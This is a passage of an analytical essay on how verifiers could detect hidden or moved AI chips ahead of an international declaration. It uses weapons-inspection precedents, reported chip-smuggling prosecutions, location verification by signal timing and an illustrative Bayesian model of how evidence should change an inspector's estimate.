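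Libya agreed to give up its chemical weapons after negotiations with the United States and Britain, and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004. The OPCW verified what it declared. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities reported filled chemical shells and bombs that his government had not declared, and inspectors confirmed them in January 2012. The weapons were at Ruwagha, where Libya also kept its declared mustard agent. Libya had appeared to cooperate, and inspectors had visited the site, but the weapons came to light only after the government fell.

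Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and the threat of American air strikes. By June 2014 it had shipped out all the chemicals it had declared. But an OPCW team set up that April to examine the declaration found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had reported none. Syria in effect had a correction window with no end date. It amended its declaration at least 17 times, often only after inspectors had found something. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The convention's members imposed their main formal penalty in 2021, when they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated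 that more than 100 sites might need attention.

South Africa wanted inspectors to believe it. It dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its first declaration that October included the bombs' uranium without saying where it had come from. Inspectors found an apparent discrepancy in the output of an enrichment plant and largely resolved it by working through years of daily operating records. When President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993, South Africa gave inspectors access to former weapons sites and staff. They soon reported no sign that the declaration was incomplete, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons designs before the announcement, but it had kept the plant's production figures, which were the records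 that mattered for the count.

Four of these five governments hid something even though they knew inspectors would come. This is weak evidence that later checks do not deter, because the sample is biased: a state that considered hiding weapons and decided against it would leave nothing for historians to find. The good record Baker reports for the strongest inspection systems has a similar weakness, because it includes at most a few known attempts at a serious violation.

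### What would replace the chemical evidence

Chips leave nothing like the traces that exposed North Korea and Syria. An empty building may still have heavy cables and cooling pipes, but these show only that it could have housed chips, not how many there were or where they went. A finished model fits on a few storage drives. If inspectors find the chips, however, serial numbers may identify the first buyer, which is better evidence of origin than most chemical samples provide.

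Verifiers would have to rely on the other methods. The growth medium in Iraq is the most encouraging example, because inspectors started from an import total and demanded an explanation for the excess. Inspectors could use sales records in the same way for imported chips. South Africa's operating records are a weaker guide. Inspectors there could compare the plant's logs with the physical composition of the uranium, whereas a data centre's logs are computer files that its owner can rewrite. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning some of the recorded work on trusted machines, but this would check only the declared chips, because a hidden stock has no official log.

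Iraq's experience also suggests that a company or government that secretly scraps the chips it once hid may never be able to prove they are gone, and its rivals may go on counting them as a threat. An amnesty should therefore cover chips an owner wants to destroy as well as those it wants to keep, so that inspectors can watch the destruction and record the serial numbers.

Libya's undeclared shells are the most difficult precedent for verifiers. They stayed secret for more than seven years and were still dangerous when the new government reported them. Most chips hidden for that long would no longer work, and their owner would have had several years to use them.

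## What movements before a declaration would leave behind

Verifiers may notice that chips have been moved even if they never find them. Moving 5,000 chips takes lorries, paperwork and a new building, and usually leaves a gap somewhere else. Observers can therefore watch for changes in orders, ownership, location and power use during the notice period without knowing how many chips a party owns in total. But chips also move for ordinary reasons, often in the same way.

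No government has yet had to watch for movements ahead of an AI declaration. The nearest cases are US prosecutions for breaking export controls, in which the defendants allegedly hid the chips' destination, not their existence. These cases are also a biased sample because they include only schemes that investigators discovered.

### Five acts and the traces to expect

| Act | Change to look for | Ordinary event that looks the same | Who could see it |
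|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Orders jump, and buyers ask for earlier delivery | A new chip model, a new data centre, fear of a price rise | Manufacturers, lenders, customs |
| Moving abroad | More re-exports, new leases in foreign data centres, trade figures that stop matching | Trips for testing or repair, a cloud company's expansion, differences in customs rules | Customs services at both ends, foreign landlords |
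| Relabelling | Chips change category in the accounts, or pass to a new company or a military body | A merger, a bankruptcy sale, a defence contract | Auditors, banks, company registries, customs |
| Dispersal | More holdings just under the threshold than before | Standard server sizes, a company opening branches | Resellers, hosting companies |
| Concealment | Servers stop receiving updates or repairs, or a site's power use falls with no recorded sale | Failed chips, a new repair contractor, a tenant leaving | Manufacturers, power companies |

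If a government is behind the movement, it controls its own customs service, registries and power companies. Foreign observers would then have to rely on satellites, intelligence, manufacturers outside the country and customs officers at the other end of each shipment.

### Early orders and foreign shipments

US prosecutors have described a rush to beat the diffusion rule, which companies were due to start following in mid-May 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, quotes a message that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, allegedly sent to a customer in South-East Asia: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

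No outsider could have read that message, but Supermicro could see its own sales. The customer had bought $99.7 million of servers in the 2024 financial year. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Department of Justice alleges that the scheme sent five times as much, $510 million of servers, to China within about three weeks in spring 2025. Growth on that scale is worth questioning, though honest cloud companies were also growing very quickly.

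Orders placed after a surge can help to explain it. If a company that usually orders 10,000 chips a quarter brings half of its next order forward, it orders 15,000 and then 5,000. A company whose business has grown orders 15,000 in both quarters. But the drop that distinguishes the first company may come after the baseline date.

One large shipment is weak evidence that someone is moving chips ahead of a deadline. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, mapped several routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* calls this likely preparation for tighter US controls that April. That is doubtful because Washington gave no warning of the April restriction. The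 restriction also covered the H20, whereas the chips that C4ADS traced through South-East Asia and India were models that US rules already barred from Hong Kong. An observer would need several years of the importer's trade records to know whether $8.7 million in a day was unusual.

Chips that go abroad through an intermediary have two sets of papers, and the first may be in order. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports the charges against Greg Lui, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. US rules did not then require a licence for exports to those two countries, and officials at the American port could have seen only the first leg. In a separate Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers went on to China, according to EconoTimes.

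Trade statistics from both the exporting and importing countries can show this kind of movement. Suppose Taiwan records $500 million of servers leaving for Malaysia in a year, and Malaysia records $350 million arriving. Part of the $150 million gap may come from goods still at sea in December, or from customs codes that put AI servers in the same category as ordinary computers. If the gap was about the same in each of the previous five years, those explanations probably account for it. If it was usually $20 million, then either the trade or the way it is recorded has changed.

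Individual shipping records can also help identify suspicious movements. Tom's Hardware reports that some valuable shipments in the C4ADS data had no recorded weight or freight cost and had suspiciously round declared values. Chips normally travel from Taiwan to Vietnam and back for testing, but onward shipment to Hong Kong needs more explanation.

The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments. They did this only where they already suspected diversion, so trackers can confirm a suspicion but are unlikely to reveal diversion that nobody suspected.

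### New names for chips and their owners

The best court records of relabelling come from the Operation Gatekeeper investigation. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips with falsified shipping papers. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the false descriptions included "adapter modules" and "adapter cards".

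In a related case, prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that an undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025 and that agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

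Few people outside such a warehouse could notice a changed label, but the buyers were conspicuous. According to Covering Katy News, Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, and it sat inactive until October 2024, when it began buying chips while operating from a vacant office suite. It had almost no assets but received more than $50 million in transfers from China. In a Florida case, prosecutors say Janford Realtor bought Nvidia chips without ever having completed a property deal. Banks and suppliers could have compared each firm's purchases with its past business. But genuine AI start-ups also appear suddenly with foreign money, so a supplier should first ask for an explanation.

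Chips can also change owners without anyone misdescribing them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that Chinese-owned firms controlled two of Nvidia's Californian customers, one of which had changed its name after the US blacklisted its parent. Nvidia classed its sales to one of them as American, and some of these companies then leased or sold chips to firms in South-East Asia. Someone who used only Nvidia's sales by country would place those chips in California. The table of owners before the notice period would therefore need to include parent companies, and observers would have to keep updating it because companies often rename and sell subsidiaries.

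A transfer to the armed forces would be harder to trace, because the ministry receiving the chips may classify its records. The company's accounts might still show assets leaving without a named buyer or any income from a sale. In 1990 other governments learned only from the Soviet declaration that the army had reassigned three divisions to the naval infantry. Published accounts might give earlier warning of a chip transfer, although a state-owned company may publish very little.

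### Small holdings and servers that go quiet

No one has documented a case of dispersal, because no state yet requires owners above a certain size to declare their chips. As a loose analogy, many more French companies have 49 employees than 50, because stricter labour rules begin at 50. Verifiers could look for a similar excess of chip owners just below a declaration threshold.

Many owners would sit just under the declaration limit even if nobody had changed their holdings. The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, so an honest owner of two standard H100 servers, with eight chips each, is just small enough not to declare. Suppose a survey in 2028 finds 1,000 owners with two servers and 400 with three, and a survey in 2030 finds 1,300 and 100. About 300 owners have probably sold a server or split one off. Someone with only the 2030 figures would see 1,300 small owners and no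 reason for concern.

The first sign of concealed servers might be a gap in the manufacturer's support records. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* quotes an Nvidia spokesman who says the company tracks GPU transactions, including second-hand sales of older chips, and does not support or repair restricted products. If a server received updates every month and then none for half a year, Nvidia could ask why. There may be an innocent reason, since banks and armed forces often disconnect machines from the internet for security. The method also cannot detect when already smuggled chips disappear, because those never had a support record.

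Power companies can look for a fall in consumption. Koopmanschap and Barten note that AI data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A steady load is therefore weak evidence of what is inside a building. A fall from 10 megawatts to 2 is more informative if the site is a known AI data centre, because its owner has switched off about 8,000 H100-equivalents and ought to know where they are. The owner may have sold them or be preparing the hall for newer chips.

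Chips can also leave a trace in the models trained on them. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes how a research group called UnemploymentLabs examined models with public weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights start as random values that depend partly on how many processor cores generate them. The group tested which hardware reproduced the patterns in the published weights and matched six Chinese models to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. It stressed that this did not show where the chips were or whether anyone had broken the rules, and renting them abroad appeared to be legal at the time. If a party declared no Blackwell chips, a match would still be a good reason to ask whose it had used. The method would not detect a secret project that never published its model.

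### What location verification can and cannot show

Location verification is any method a regulator uses to establish where a chip is. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compared five kinds: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and geolocation based on timing signals met all four requirements.

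In the timing method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The delay sets a maximum distance. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. An owner who delayed the reply would only make the chip look further away. An unusually slow reply is therefore worth investigating, though a poor connection is the more likely cause.

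CSET designed its comparison for export controls, where the main question is whether a chip has reached a forbidden country. Checking a declaration requires knowing which building the chip is in. The same 10-millisecond reply could come from a declared data centre in Malaysia or from an unregistered warehouse an hour's drive away. Repeated checks could reveal that a chip had crossed a continent or stopped responding, but would probably miss a short move. They also would not show who owned the chip or what it was doing.

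CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections. Feldgoise describes the checks as a way to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, and says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

Physical inspections also have weaknesses. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the customer's warehouses in South-East Asia. Prosecutors say that the machines were non-working replicas, and that during the audit a compliance worker was elsewhere, being entertained at the customer's expense. The real servers had allegedly gone to China. That December, according to the US Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded a broker named Willy Sun helping to transfer serial-number stickers to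 replicas before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

Inspectors who had switched on a random sample and read each chip's identity electronically would probably have found the replicas. A record over time might also have helped, because the customer said it had bought the servers for its own use, yet it kept ordering more while they were still in warehouses.

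### Why observation must start before anyone expects an agreement

An observer can detect a movement only by comparing the current count with an earlier one. If an owner moved 10,000 of its 50,000 chips to a secret site in 2029, an observer who first looked in 2030 would count 40,000 and have no sign that any had moved. Western officials avoided this problem in 1990 because they had Soviet figures for July 1988.

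Investigators can search existing sales invoices, customs entries and satellite photographs years later, but other evidence disappears unless somebody decides to keep it. A power company may delete hourly readings, a data centre may overwrite its network logs, and technicians forget which servers left on which lorry. Governments that wanted the option of verifying a declaration would need to preserve this evidence first.

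Verifiers need to know how much the figures usually vary, which one snapshot cannot show. If one site in a hundred loses half its load in a normal month, ten such sites among a thousand would be normal. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Its earlier investigation found $6.48 million worth over several years. The two totals cannot show whether purchases were rising, because the periods differ and many contracts may not name the chips.

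The existing sources are useful but incomplete. According to Tavenner, the Commerce Department relies on trade and licence data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. CNAS has proposed that exporters also notify the department when controlled chips are exported, re-exported or change ownership. A register of these notifications would record most of the foreign movements in the table as they happened. It would not cover chips made in China or transfers inside the United States unless governments extended it.

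A new international census of AI chips could warn owners that a limit was coming, and anyone with a reason to hide chips might begin at once. Records collected for export enforcement, tax or electricity planning would be less of a warning, because governments have reasons to want them with or without an agreement. But these records would be less complete, and companies would reasonably object if officials later used confidential data for a different purpose.

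### How much one sign should change an estimate

Suppose that 1,000 companies own chips and 100 of them are hiding some. Suppose also that a sign such as an unexplained fall in power use appears at 40 percent of the companies hiding chips and 10 percent of the rest. Inspectors would see the sign at 40 companies that are hiding chips and 90 that aren't, so a company showing it has about a 31 percent chance (40 ÷ 130) of hiding chips.

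A second sign with the same frequencies, independent of the first, would appear at 16 of the 40 hiders and 9 of the 90 honest companies. The chance rises to 16 ÷ 25, or 64 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same results through odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if hiding ÷ chance of the sign if honest)

The odds that a company is hiding chips start at 1 to 9, then rise to 4 to 9 after one sign and 16 to 9, or 64 percent, after two. These inputs are invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 1 percent of companies were hiding chips, two signs would raise the chance to 14 percent.

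The multiplication works only for independent signs. Suppose a customs record shows chips going to an unknown buyer, and a trade database and a newspaper both report the shipment based on that record. Investigators have three documents but only one independent sign, so the estimate stays at 31 percent.

Some signs overlap less obviously. A fall in power use and an end to software updates appear in different companies' records, but both happen when an owner retires a rack of old servers. Suppose that, among companies whose power use has fallen, updates also stop at 80 percent of the honest ones and 90 percent of the hiders. The end of updates then raises the estimated probability of hiding only from 31 to 33 percent.

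Signs of hiding also become less useful once owners expect an agreement, because honest companies change their behaviour too. If 40 percent of hiders and 30 percent of honest companies order chips early, an early order raises the chance that a company is hiding chips only from 10 to 13 percent. Before the notice period starts, observers could measure how common a sign is among ordinary companies. They would still have to guess how common it is among hiders, since court cases cover only the companies that got caught.

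### A question, an inspection or an accusation

How sure verifiers need to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let B be the benefit of acting against a party that is hiding chips, and H the harm of acting against an honest one. If p is the chance of hiding, acting makes sense when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Asking a question does little harm. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20 percent. An inspection interrupts work and may expose commercial or military secrets. If its harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. A false public accusation could wreck the agreement. If its harm is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 95 percent.

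| Independent signs, each four times likelier under hiding | Chance of hiding | Response on these illustrative thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Keep watching |
| One | 31% | Ask the owner |
| Two | 64% | Inspect the site |
| Three | 88% | Widen the inspection and interview staff |
| Four | 97% | Accuse the party |

Even where the table recommends an inspection, 9 of every 25 companies visited would be honest. Inspectors should therefore be able to visit without implying guilt, and an owner who can produce an invoice or show them the missing chips should be cleared quickly. Verifiers are also unlikely to find four independent signs. An accusation would be much safer with direct evidence, such as undeclared chips whose serial numbers match a sale to that party. Before the 2003 war, several governments took gaps in Iraq's records as evidence of weapons it had already destroyed.

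Buying chips early or sending them abroad during the notice period usually breaks no rule, and no inspectorate exists yet to demand entry. A government that sees a suspicious movement can therefore only raise it privately or save the evidence until the declaration arrives. Raising it early gives an honest owner time to find the paperwork, but it also lets a dishonest one prepare an answer.
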